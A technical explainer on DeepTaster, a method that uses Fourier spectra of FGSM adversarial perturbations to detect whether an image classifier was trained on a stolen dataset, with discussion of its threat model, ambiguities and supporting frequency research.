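# Detecting whether a neural network was trained on a stolen dataset using adversarial fingerprints

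## What the test is meant to detect

Large, well-labelled datasets for training neural networks are expensive to gather. Dataset copyright auditing is the study of how to tell, from a finished model, whether its makers used someone's dataset without permission. One method relies on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. The dataset's owner computes these perturbations on their own models, trains a classifier to recognise the patterns in them, and checks whether perturbations computed on a suspect model show the same patterns. The most fully developed version is *DeepTaster*, which a team around the security lab of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea first published in 2022.

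Suppose a company pays people to label 50,000 photographs and trains a classifier on them. An employee copies the labeled photographs, leaves, and gives them to a competitor. The competitor picks a different network design, starts it from fresh random numbers, trains it on the copied data and sells access to the result. Theft like this is plausible. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, cites a report by the security firm Tessian that 40% of US employees, on leaving a job, took data they had generated. Outsiders can get at training data too. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies such data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had confirmed a security breach, though reports that customers' datasets leaked were unconfirmed.

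### Why comparing the models misses the theft

The company can't detect the use of its dataset by matching the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the competitor's model against those of its own. The two networks have different designs, so they may not have the same number of weights, and neither network's weights were derived from the other's.

Better statistics would not help the standard tests detect this case, because they define it as innocent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the weights of two models and computes how surprising their resemblance would be if each had started from its own random numbers. The method works very well for that purpose, and among 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, it identified all 69 pairs that shared an origin. But the paper treats two models with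 different random starts as independent "even if both models were trained on the same data". The test would therefore clear the competitor, which is the correct result under that definition.

The same convention appears in tests that compare models' behaviour instead of their weights. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepJudge, the system that DeepTaster is compared against. DeepJudge computes up to six distances between the owner's model and a suspect, such as the gap in their accuracy on the same adversarial images, and judges the suspect a copy if most of the distances fall below set thresholds. To set those thresholds, Chen and colleagues use two groups of models that they know are not copies. The first group was trained on a separate half of the data, and the second on the same data as the owner's model but from a different random start. Apart from its different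 design, the competitor's model would belong in the second group.

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) still follows this convention. It defines an independent model as one trained from scratch without access to the protected model, and the definition does not mention access to the training data. The paper also builds on the observation that a model's boundaries between classes are highly specific to that model, even when two models share a training set.

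A good test for protecting a model ignores similarities that arise because two models saw the same data. The company in the example needs to detect those similarities, because it wants to know whether the suspect model learned from its photographs. Du and colleagues write the problem as a function g(x, f(x)) → 0 or 1, where x is the owner's dataset, f is the suspect model, and 1 means infringement. They also distinguish between audits of a single sample, of everything one user contributed, and of a whole dataset. DeepTaster audits whole datasets, so a positive verdict does not identify any particular photograph that the competitor used.

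### Terms

The *protected dataset* is the one whose unauthorised use the owner wants to detect. A *victim model* is one that the owner trains on this dataset or has someone else train on it. The *suspect model* is the one being tested, and a *benign model* is a control trained without the protected dataset.

*Training* is the stage at which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights on labelled examples to reduce a loss function, a numerical score of the model's errors. This definition follows the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. A trained classifier assigns every possible image to a class, and its *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes.

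An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change δ, often invisible to a person, that pushes an image across a model's decision boundary. The original image x, called the *seed image*, has correct label y, and δ is chosen so that the model's answer to x + δ is no longer y. Since the boundary differs between models, the same seed image generally needs a different perturbation for each model, so the perturbation carries some information about the model. How much of that information concerns the training data is a separate question.

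*White-box access* means access to a model's parameters and gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the input or the weights to raise or lower the loss fastest. *Black-box access* means access to the outputs alone. NIST defines both terms by what an attacker knows, but in an audit the investigator needs the access. DeepTaster requires white-box access because it computes perturbations from the suspect model's gradients. An owner who can only send images to a competitor's website and read the labels cannot run it as designed.

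A *fingerprint* is a property that an investigator measures on a finished model or dataset, with nothing added to either beforehand. A *watermark* is a mark that the owner adds in order to find it later. For example, the owner of a dataset can add a small visual trigger to chosen images. A model trained on those images then learns to associate the trigger with a label the owner picked in advance (*HoneyImage*, 2025). Usage is not settled, and *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) classes watermarks as "invasive fingerprinting" and calls fingerprints with nothing added "intrinsic". DeepTaster is a fingerprint in the narrower sense. Much of its appeal is that an owner who took no precautions before the theft can still use it.

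*DeepTaster* uses the term "dataset intelligence" for what its method detects, but never formally defines it. From its usage, the term seems to mean whatever characteristics a model acquires from its training dataset. These might include the range of classes, the typical colours and textures, the size of the images, or the quirks of individual photographs. The differences between these matter to the dataset's owner, because a competitor could acquire most of them honestly by collecting similar pictures. Without a definition, the test in practice detects whatever the second classifier learns to recognise.

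### What the thief holds

*DEEPTASTER* (Park, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2023), the slides for a conference talk on the method, describes theft from a business that sells predictions. A company trains a model on its dataset, a provider hosts the model, and clients pay to query it. Insiders may steal the dataset or the model, and malicious users may steal the model. The thief then has the model, all or part of the dataset, or both, and aims to build a model from what was stolen and profit from it.

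The threat model, the set of assumptions about what the adversary has and wants, also requires that the resulting model be accurate enough to sell. A thief could always escape detection by scrambling the model until no trace of its origin remained, but nobody would buy it, so the test only has to withstand changes that leave the model usable.

Park and colleagues list eight scenarios. The table describes the thief's access, which is unrelated to how much of the suspect model the investigator can see.

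| Scenario | What the thief does | Access to dataset | Access to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-architecture | Trains a new model, possibly of another design, on the stolen data | Full | None |
| Data augmentation | Expands the stolen data with altered copies of the images, then trains on them | Full | None |
| Model retraining | Trains a new model on a portion of the data | Partial | None |
| Transfer learning | Adapts the stolen model to a dataset of the thief's own | None | Full |
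| Model fine-tuning | Continues to train the stolen model on a portion of the data | Partial | Full |
| Model pruning | Removes the less important weights or units from the stolen model | Full | Full |
| Data augmentation with transfer learning | Combines altered copies of the data with adaptation of the stolen model | Full | Full |
| Transfer learning from a pretrained model | Takes a model that someone else has already trained and adapts it to the stolen data | Full | None |

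The list of scenarios has some inconsistencies. For pruning, the access table in *DeepTaster* gives the thief the full dataset, but in the accompanying text the thief steals only the model. The model retraining scenario has two names, and its abbreviation in the slides, SAA, doesn't match the one in the table above. None of the eight scenarios covers model extraction, in which the thief sends queries to the victim's service, collects the answers and trains a copy on them. Chen and colleagues treat this as one of three main threats.

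The competitor in the opening example falls under the multi-architecture scenario. In four of the eight scenarios, the thief has no access to the model, and only a test for stolen data can be expected to catch these. Fine-tuning and pruning start from stolen weights, and DeepJudge already targeted both.

Transfer learning differs from the other cases because the thief never uses the protected dataset directly. The dataset can influence the suspect model only through the stolen weights, and that influence may have faded as the thief trained the model on other images. Park and colleagues still want a positive verdict here. Their stated goal is to detect whether the victim's dataset or model was used to make the suspect. This is broader than their paper's title suggests, and it means that a positive verdict doesn't show which of the two the thief took.

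### The benchmark datasets and network designs

In their experiments, Park and colleagues use public image collections in place of a company's secret data. They treat CIFAR-10 as the protected dataset and use models trained on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet as the benign models.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, also in ten classes.
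- ImageNet, in its usual benchmark form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Models that researchers have already trained on it are a common starting point for transfer learning.
- Tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, 64 pixels square.

Park and colleagues train three architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and the connections between them, before training sets the weights. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local features. The parameter counts below are for the standard ImageNet versions, and versions for smaller images can have fewer parameters.

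- ResNet18 has 18 layers, with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, and about 12 million parameters.
- VGG16 is a plain stack of 16 layers and has about 138 million parameters.
- DenseNet161 has 161 layers, each of which receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, and about 29 million parameters.

A ResNet18 and a VGG16 trained on the same photographs are thus fair stand-ins for the company's model and the competitor's. The VGG16 has more than ten times as many weights as the ResNet18, so their weights can't be meaningfully compared one by one.

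### From seed image to verdict

The whole procedure takes five steps. The owner can complete four of them before any suspect turns up.

1. The owner trains victim models of several architectures on the protected dataset. For each victim model and each seed image, the owner computes an adversarial perturbation, then subtracts the seed image so that only the perturbation remains.
2. The owner converts each perturbation into a picture of its frequencies with a discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which breaks an image down into fine and coarse wave patterns and records the strength of each. Shifting the result so that the coarsest patterns sit in the centre, and taking logarithms so that weak patterns stay visible, gives the *adversarial DFT image*.
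3. The owner trains a *meta-classifier*, a classifier whose inputs are measurements taken from other models, on these adversarial DFT images. It sees examples from victim models only, and learns to score how far a new image departs from them.
4. The owner runs a further set of models, the validation models, through the first two steps, and uses their scores to fix a threshold. An adversarial DFT image that scores below the threshold counts as a match.
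5. The owner computes adversarial DFT images from the suspect model in the same way and passes them to the meta-classifier. The share that it accepts is the *theft image rate*. If the rate is above 50%, the verdict is theft.

If a suspect model's perturbations match for 80 of 100 seed images, its theft image rate is 80%, and the owner concludes that the suspect was built using the protected dataset or a model trained on it. With 20 matches, the owner clears the suspect. The rate measures the share of perturbations that resemble those of the victim models, not the probability of theft. How strongly a high rate points to theft depends on how often innocent models produce the same resemblance.

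## How the probe images are made

*DeepTaster* sets out the making of an adversarial DFT image as its Algorithm 1, which is only a few lines long. For one model f and one seed image x, the steps are:

1. x′ = FGSM(f, x), the adversarial version of the seed image, which comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).
2. δ = x′ − x, the perturbation.
3. F = DFT(δ), the perturbation's discrete Fourier transform.
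4. A = log(shift(F)), the finished adversarial DFT image.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a cheap way to make a classifier fail. The formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(f(x), y))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the seed image, y is the image's label, and J is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number for each value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function turns each number into +1, −1 or (rarely) 0, and the step size ε sets how far each value moves.

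Suppose the gradient is 0.002 at one pixel and −5 at another. With ε = 0.09, FGSM brightens the first pixel by 0.09 and darkens the second by 0.09, even though the model is far more sensitive to the second. Because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel in the image changes by the same amount, either up or down.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude change fools a good classifier. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every term in the sum goes up, and the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. With an average weight size of 0.001 and a step of 0.09, the total rises by about 13.5, although no value moved by more than 0.09. Neural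 networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and found that it reliably fooled a wide variety of them.

The method is fast because it computes the gradient only once. Backpropagation, which training uses to find how each weight affects the loss, also gives the gradient for the pixels.

Park and colleagues set the step size ε to 0.09 and generate the images with Foolbox, a software library of adversarial attacks. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, a step of 0.1 means a change of 10% of the range between the lowest and highest possible values, so 0.09 is 9% of the range, or about 23 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. That is fairly large for photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST digits and 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, where a convolutional network got 87% of the altered images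 wrong. On ImageNet, they showed a photograph altered with a step of 0.007, a change nobody could see. Someone trying to slip an altered image past a human would want a small step, but an auditor doesn't need to hide the changes.

The step size ε mainly affects how many seed images fool the model. Doubling ε doubles every entry of δ without changing its sign. It also doubles every entry of the spectrum, so every entry shifts by the same constant when the procedure takes logarithms.

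Step 2 subtracts the original image because the attack software returns the image with the FGSM perturbation already added, and the investigator wants only the perturbation. Some values in the result can differ slightly from ±0.09, because a pixel that is already almost white cannot get brighter by the full 0.09.

### Each model gets its own perturbations

The formula contains f, so the owner has to recompute the perturbations for each model, using the same seed images and procedure. To test a suspect model, the owner computes the gradient of its loss for each seed image, which gives a new set of perturbations.

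DeepTaster's evidence is the shape of the perturbation, and it uses the suspect model's answers only to check that the perturbation worked. Many other fingerprinting tests, including DeepJudge, replay a fixed set of inputs and use the suspect's answers as evidence.

An investigator trying to identify a dataset has good reason to avoid replaying images, because adversarial examples transfer between models. An image made to fool one model often fools others, including, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, models with other architectures or trained on other subsets of the data. If a replayed image fools the suspect model, this might only mean that the image fools nearly every model. Fresh perturbations avoid this problem because the investigator never carries an image from one model to another, but they require the suspect model's gradients.

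*DeepTaster* reports that each image takes about 0.3 seconds to compute, so the 1,888 images used in its experiments take a little under ten minutes per model.

### From perturbation to spectrum

For a single row of N pixels, the discrete Fourier transform is

F(k) = Σ δ(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

In this formula, δ(n) is the change at pixel n, and i is the square root of −1. The frequency k is the number of complete waves that fit across the row, and the exponential term describes such a wave. Multiplying the perturbation by the wave and adding up the products measures how closely the two follow each other. The magnitude of the complex number F(k) gives the strength of the wave, and the angle gives the position of its peaks. At k = 0 the wave is flat, so F(0) is the sum of the changes. For a two-dimensional image, the transform runs along the rows and then down the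 columns.

For a row of four pixels and a step of 0.09, a model gradient with the signs (+, −, +, −) gives the perturbation (0.09, −0.09, 0.09, −0.09). At k = 2, the wave's values are 1, −1, 1, −1, which have the same signs as the perturbation, so F(2) = 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.36. At all other frequencies, the products sum to zero.

Suppose another model, given the same seed image, has the signs (+, +, −, −). At k = 1 the wave has the values 1, −i, −1, i, so F(1) = 0.18 − 0.18i, which has a magnitude of about 0.25. The wave at k = 3 is the same wave run backwards, so for real-valued pixels F(3) always has the same magnitude as F(1).

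| Signs of the gradient | Strength at k = 0 (flat) | k = 1 (middle) | k = 2 (highest) | k = 3 (middle, reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, −, +, − | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| +, +, −, − | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The transform distinguishes the two perturbations because one pattern alternates at every pixel and the other at every second pixel. An average or a total would not distinguish them, since both perturbations change every pixel by the same amount and increase half of the pixels.

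The squared strengths in each row of the table also add up to the same total of about 0.13. This holds for all FGSM perturbations with the same step and image size, as long as every pixel moves by the full step. The spectra of two models can therefore differ only in how they spread this total over the frequencies.

Step 4 of the algorithm is mostly for presentation, but it matters when a classifier takes pictures as input. The transform lists the frequencies in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. The shift changes this to 2, 3, 0, 1, which puts the flat component (frequency 0) as near the centre as four positions allow, with finer waves further out. In two dimensions, the shift moves the coarse patterns from the corners of the picture to the middle.

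The logarithm compresses the wide range of values. In one colour channel of a 224 × 224 pixel image, a perturbation that followed a single wave perfectly would have a strength of about 4,500 at that wave's frequency, while random pluses and minuses of the same size would have a strength of about 20 at each frequency. On an ordinary scale, a spectrum with one strong peak would look like a bright dot on a black background. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 4,500 and 20 become roughly 3.7 and 1.3, so both remain visible.

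The values of F are complex, so drawing them as brightness requires taking their magnitudes first, a step that Algorithm 1 doesn't list. This discards their angles, which encode the positions of the waves. For example, the sign patterns (+, −, +, −) and (−, +, −, +) differ at every pixel, but their spectra have identical magnitudes because the second pattern is the first shifted by one pixel. The spectrum therefore shows the perturbation's texture but little about where that texture is in the image.

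### Seed images

Park and colleagues pick 1,888 CIFAR-10 images at random as seeds. They use CIFAR-10 seeds whichever dataset is being protected, so even a model trained on handwritten digits is given photographs of animals and vehicles. They split the seeds into a training part and a validation part, and test suspect models with the validation part, so the meta-classifier was not trained on perturbations from those seeds.

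FGSM needs a label y for each seed image, but a seed's original label may not fit the model being tested. CIFAR-10 labels frogs as 6, for example, which is the label for the numeral 6 in a digit classifier. Whenever the seeds come from a different domain than the model's own images, Park and colleagues use the model's prediction as y instead. If the digit classifier labels a frog as 3, then y is 3, and the perturbation pushes the model's prediction away from 3.

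The replacement is probably needed because of how Foolbox works. If the model's prediction already differed from the image's label, older releases skipped the attack and returned the image unaltered. A frog with label 6 that the model classified as a 3 would therefore have counted as a success, and subtracting the seed would have left a blank perturbation with nothing to transform.

After the attack, Park and colleagues keep only the images that change the model's answer. Each model has 1,888 adversarial DFT images, the same as the number of seeds, so the filter can't have removed many unless the researchers drew replacements.

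Using CIFAR-10 seeds in every experiment means the owner doesn't need seeds from the protected dataset, but it complicates one comparison. When CIFAR-10 is itself the protected dataset, the seeds resemble the victim models' training images but not those of the benign MNIST models, which could explain some of the difference between their spectra. The experiments with Tiny-ImageNet as the protected dataset are evidence against this being the full explanation. Their seeds come from outside the protected dataset, and *DeepTaster* still reports detecting every model of a different architecture trained on the stolen data. But Tiny-ImageNet also consists of photographs, so CIFAR-10 seeds are much more similar to its images than to MNIST's handwritten digits.

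Park and colleagues "surmise" that any random images would work as seeds. They leave the effect of this choice, and a method for choosing good seeds, to future work. The owner of an X-ray dataset, for example, has no result showing whether to use X-rays or holiday photos.

The models take images 224 pixels square. The images in all three benchmark datasets are smaller, so they must be enlarged 3.5 times in each direction for Tiny-ImageNet, 7 times for CIFAR-10 and 8 times for MNIST. Enlarging an image adds no finer detail, so a model trained on images enlarged 8 times might well respond differently to fine patterns than one trained on images enlarged 3.5 times. If so, the spectra would partly reflect the original size of the images.

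### Where the published description is unclear

Anyone who tries to rebuild DeepTaster from the paper has to settle two points that the text leaves open.

The first concerns the size of the perturbation. The FGSM formula in *DeepTaster* has an L∞ limit, so no single value may change by more than ε. But the description of the experiments mentions the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and gives ε = 0.09 in the same sentence. The two readings lead to different attacks. The current version of Foolbox calls the L∞ attack "FGSM" and the L2 attack "FGM", for fast gradient method. CleverHans, another library of attacks, makes the same distinction. The L2 attack scales the gradient itself instead of taking its sign, so sensitive pixels change a lot and others hardly at all, and the spectrum of the result would look different.

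The L∞ reading is more likely. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a colour image by 0.09 has an L2 length of about 35. If the total L2 length could be only 0.09, the typical value would change by about 0.0002, a small fraction of one brightness level. Such a perturbation would probably fool the model on many fewer seeds, which is hard to reconcile with 1,888 successful images per model. When Park and colleagues mentioned ℓ2, they may have been describing a setting that only measures the perturbation, although the paper doesn't confirm this. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation of an older release, describes an FGSM attack with such a setting. The attack adds the sign of the gradient, and a separate "distance" setting determines how the result is measured, by default as the mean squared difference.

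Algorithm 1 applies the Fourier transform to the difference δ, but the accompanying text describes applying it to the whole adversarial image x′. The discrepancy matters because the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the spectrum of x′ contains the spectrum of the seed photograph as well as the spectrum of δ.

Suppose the seed image in the four-pixel example has the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. With the signs (+, −, +, −), the strengths of the adversarial image are 2.4, 0.2, 0.36 and 0.2. Only the 0.36 comes from the model. The other three come from the photograph and would be the same for any model. A classifier could perhaps learn to ignore this large, irrelevant signal, but the signal would make its task harder.

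Everything else about the method suggests that the algorithm is right and the text is a slip. The *DeepTaster* slides show a step labelled "Extract" between the adversarial image and the transform. The paper also describes its pictures as completely blacked out in the spatial domain (as ordinary pixels, before any transform). A difference of a few percent would look black, whereas a full adversarial image would look like a slightly noisy photograph.

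The paper's DFT formula also has a smaller error, summing from 0 to N where the standard definition stops at N − 1. Standard software routines use the correct version.

### Does the Fourier transform earn its place?

The transform is reversible, so in principle anything a classifier could learn from the full spectrum is already in the pixels, and taking magnitudes removes information. A sufficiently good classifier might therefore be able to skip the step.

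Park and colleagues tested the DFT's contribution by removing it. They ran each scenario ten times, and without the DFT the method detected at most one of the ten thefts in each (0 to 10%). With it, the method detects most or all of them. This is the clearest result among the tests of the method's design, and the gap is far too large to put down to chance.

The four-pixel patterns illustrate the likely reason. Two models' perturbations may have the same texture but with the pluses and minuses in different places, so they look unrelated when compared pixel by pixel even though their spectra look alike. Park and colleagues cite earlier work by Harder and colleagues on detecting adversarial images, which similarly found that small changes that seem random in the pixels can be systematic in the frequencies. The ablation doesn't address whether those systematic patterns come from the training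 data.

*DeepTaster* reports another measurement in support of the transform. Among models trained on the same dataset, the mean squared difference was 0.0074 between adversarial DFT images and 0.0505 between the untransformed perturbations. The first figure is nearly seven times smaller, but this is much weaker evidence than the ablation because the two figures are on different scales. One compares logarithms of wave strengths and the other compares changes in brightness, and rescaling the images would change either figure. Two patterns of ±0.09 can't have a mean squared difference above 0.0324, so the figure of 0.0505 must involve some rescaling. The measurement also covers only similarity within a dataset. If spectra from different datasets were just as similar, the classifier couldn't tell the datasets apart.

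### A stronger attack gives a worse probe

Park and colleagues also tried replacing FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method for attacking a model. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a value moves more than ε from where it started, PGD pulls it back to the limit. By default, Foolbox starts from a random point near the seed image and runs 40 steps of one-thirtieth of ε each.

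*DeepTaster* reports that detection was about 7.7 percentage points more accurate with FGSM than with PGD. If the quality of the attack determined accuracy, PGD should have done better. The paper doesn't test an explanation, but PGD's random start is an obvious candidate. If Park and colleagues kept the default settings, two runs of PGD on the same model and seed image would produce different perturbations, and the difference between them would carry no information about the dataset. FGSM produces the same perturbation every time. It also computes every model's gradient at the seed image, while PGD computes gradients along a path that depends on the model. The path doesn't matter to an attacker who only needs the image to be misclassified, but an investigator comparing models has reason to prefer FGSM's single step, which also needs a fortieth of the gradient computations.

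### Small images work worse

Detection was worse with inputs of 32 by 32 pixels, the native size of CIFAR-10, than with the 224 by 224 pixels used in the main experiments. The larger size gives the transform 49 times as many frequencies in each colour channel (50,176 against 1,024), so it can record the texture of a perturbation in much more detail.

This is awkward for the owner, who can't choose the suspect network's input size. A network trained on 32-pixel images has learned features at that scale, so feeding it images seven times as wide would mean measuring its gradients on inputs it handles badly. Someone who stole a collection of small images could train on them at their original size, as many people do with CIFAR-10, and the owner would have to use the coarser spectra.

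## Why a perturbation might reveal the training data

DeepTaster assumes that models trained on the same dataset have decision boundaries with features in common, even if their architectures differ. It also assumes that these features shape the spectra of the models' perturbations strongly enough for a classifier to recognise them. Park and colleagues go further and call the characteristics that a specific dataset gives a model "unique". A verdict of theft depends on that stronger claim, because if many datasets could produce the same spectra, a match would be weak evidence.

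*DeepTaster* supports its premise mostly by showing that its method works on three benchmark datasets and fails without the Fourier transform. Neither result shows what the classifier has learned to recognise. Other researchers were already studying the frequencies of adversarial perturbations, mainly to understand why models are so easy to fool. *DeepTaster* cites none of the three studies from 2019 to 2021 that are most relevant to its premise, so they are a fairly independent check on it.

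### How a boundary shapes a spectrum

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network builds boundaries only along directions that help it tell the training classes apart. The researchers first tested this on 10,000 artificial points with 100 dimensions each. One direction determined a point's class, and the other 99 contained only noise. After training a network on these points, they measured its *margin*, the shortest distance from a point to the boundary when the point may move only in chosen directions. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the point could move in any of the other 99.

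For a linear classifier, a simple formula connects the margin to the gradient that FGSM uses:

margin in S = |w · x| / ‖w_S‖

Here w is the classifier's weight vector, which is also the gradient of its score. S is the set of allowed directions, and w_S is the part of w in those directions. Suppose the score w · x is 6, and the gradient's strength is 3 for coarse patterns and 0.5 for fine ones. The boundary is then 2 units away for a coarse change and 12 for a fine one. The gradient is strongest at the frequencies where the boundary is closest, so a perturbation computed from it should be strong there too. Neural networks are only roughly linear around an image, so the relation is approximate for them.

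If this is right, the training data could affect the perturbation's spectrum. The images determine which frequencies help tell the classes apart, the network learns decision boundaries that lie close to the images along those frequencies, and the perturbation concentrates on those frequencies.

### The evidence from frequency studies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that the frequencies in an adversarial perturbation depend on the model, contrary to a common view in the 2010s that these perturbations are high-frequency noise. They computed PGD perturbations for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbations for the ordinarily trained network had energy spread about evenly over all frequencies, whereas natural photographs concentrate theirs at low frequencies. The other network was adversarially trained,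 meaning that its training images included adversarial perturbations, and the perturbations computed for it had more of their energy at low frequencies. Both networks learned from the same dataset, so the dataset alone can't determine the spectrum.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then tested whether changing the data would change the boundaries. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. Either the images or a built-in preference of convolutional networks could have caused this pattern. To find out which, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. The swap only rearranges the information, and networks can still learn from it. A DenseNet-121 reached 91% accuracy on the flipped CIFAR-10, compared with 93% on the original.

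On MNIST and ImageNet the margins flipped along with the data, although they weren't exact mirror images. On CIFAR-10 the margins changed little, because they had already been nearly even across frequencies. But when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the energy of the perturbations was concentrated at low frequencies for the original images and at high frequencies for the flipped ones.

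This is the best evidence that the training data causes the spectrum, since the network's design stayed the same. It doesn't quite cover DeepTaster's case, because the flipped perturbation spectra come from adversarially trained networks. DeepTaster's victim models are trained in the ordinary way, and the evidence for such models concerns margins. Swapping all the frequencies is also a far bigger change than replacing one collection of photographs with another.

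In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary datasets, including two of the three that DeepTaster protects. They measured how strongly a ResNet-18's output responds to each frequency in a perturbation, and averaged the result over each dataset's validation images. Models trained on CIFAR-10 responded most to higher frequencies, while models trained on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet responded most to low to middle ones. They concluded that the frequency content of PGD attacks is "highly dataset-dependent". The pattern held when they replaced ResNet-18 with VGG16 and when they limited the perturbation's L2 norm instead of its largest single change.

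Randomly removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the training images reduced models' accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Models trained on the three datasets evidently rely on different frequencies, as the premise requires.

Maiya and colleagues probed each model with images from its own dataset, so some of the difference could come from the images rather than the models. DeepTaster avoids this by using the same seed images for every model, though that causes a different problem, discussed below.

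More recent work mostly agrees with Maiya and colleagues. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) applies a Fourier transform to PGD perturbations and finds that a standard ImageNet model relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The dataset wasn't the only difference, though, because the ImageNet model is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and the attack on it was half as large. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a cleaner intervention with ordinary training, using two versions of STL10, a small photograph collection. In one version, only the low frequencies carried information about an image's class, because the high frequencies came from other, randomly chosen images. The other version did the reverse. A ResNet-18 could fit both versions, but the model that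 learned from low frequencies was more robust.

### Does every dataset show the same trend?

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, seem to contradict all this. They used wavelets to split images into bands of coarser and finer detail, then measured how similar each band was before and after an attack. They report a "consistent trend" across three datasets, four architectures and two attacks, one of them FGSM. The least similar band was always the same one, which they describe as the high-frequency part of a low-frequency band.

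An attack can affect the same band most in different datasets but affect it by different amounts, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The table shows the similarity that Zhang and colleagues found in the finer half of the detail after an FGSM attack. A similarity of 1 would mean no change in pattern.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
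| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet figures are all lower than the others, which fits the idea that the measure depends on the dataset. But CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give nearly the same figures, although they have different images and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. For any one architecture, the two differ by about 0.01 at most, while changing the architecture moves the CIFAR-10 figure by up to 0.06. So the measure reflects the type of dataset, but doesn't visibly distinguish between datasets of the same type.

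The measure is crude, and Zhang and colleagues didn't design it to identify datasets. It compares attacked images with clean ones, so it depends on the images as well as the perturbation. If ImageNet photographs contain less fine detail per pixel than CIFAR-10 images, the same perturbation would change their fine bands more and give a lower similarity. The ImageNet column might therefore differ even if the perturbations had identical spectra. A single number per model could also hide differences that a classifier would find in a full spectrum.

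*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports another pattern that datasets share. Its experiments filter out the high frequencies of natural and adversarial images and then gradually restore them. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap in accuracy between natural and adversarial images grows as the higher frequencies return. The spectra could still differ between datasets, but an investigator can't attribute a perturbation to one of them just because it is generally high-frequency.

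A perturbation's spectrum depends on the attack as well as the model and the seed image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares several attacks on the same 100 images. An attack that works through an image-generating network produces perturbations concentrated at the lowest frequencies, while attacks that change pixels directly spread their energy into higher frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricts PGD to either low or high frequencies when attacking models that process both images and text, and finds success rates of 79% and 82% respectively. A model can thus be vulnerable at frequencies that hardly appear in its unrestricted perturbations. These differences between attacks are not a problem for DeepTaster as long as the owner uses the same attack on every model.

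### The comparison missing from DeepTaster

The most direct evidence for the premise would be that models trained on the same dataset produce more similar spectra than models trained on different datasets. *DeepTaster* reports a figure of 0.0074 for adversarial DFT images from models trained on the same dataset, but no comparable figure for models trained on different datasets.

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the spectra contain information about the dataset. Two perturbations made of random pluses and minuses disagree at about half of their pixels, so they look very different in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. But both of their spectra look like even grey static, and the squared difference between two pictures of static with the same average brightness is modest. The Fourier transform would therefore make the perturbations look more alike even though they are unrelated.

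Park and colleagues could easily have computed the missing figure. They compared nine pictures in each domain, one for each combination of three architectures and three datasets. Of the 36 possible pairs, they averaged the difference over only the nine in which the models share a dataset. If the average for the other 27 pairs were also around 0.0074, the similarity would not be evidence about the training data, whereas an average of 0.05 would be good support for the premise.

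A better version would use many seeds and compare how each spectrum divides its energy among frequencies. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a suitable measurement, though for a different purpose. It averages the spectrum over rings around the centre and divides by the total energy, which gives the share of energy in each frequency band. An owner could calculate these shares for every model and check whether they vary more between datasets than between architectures.

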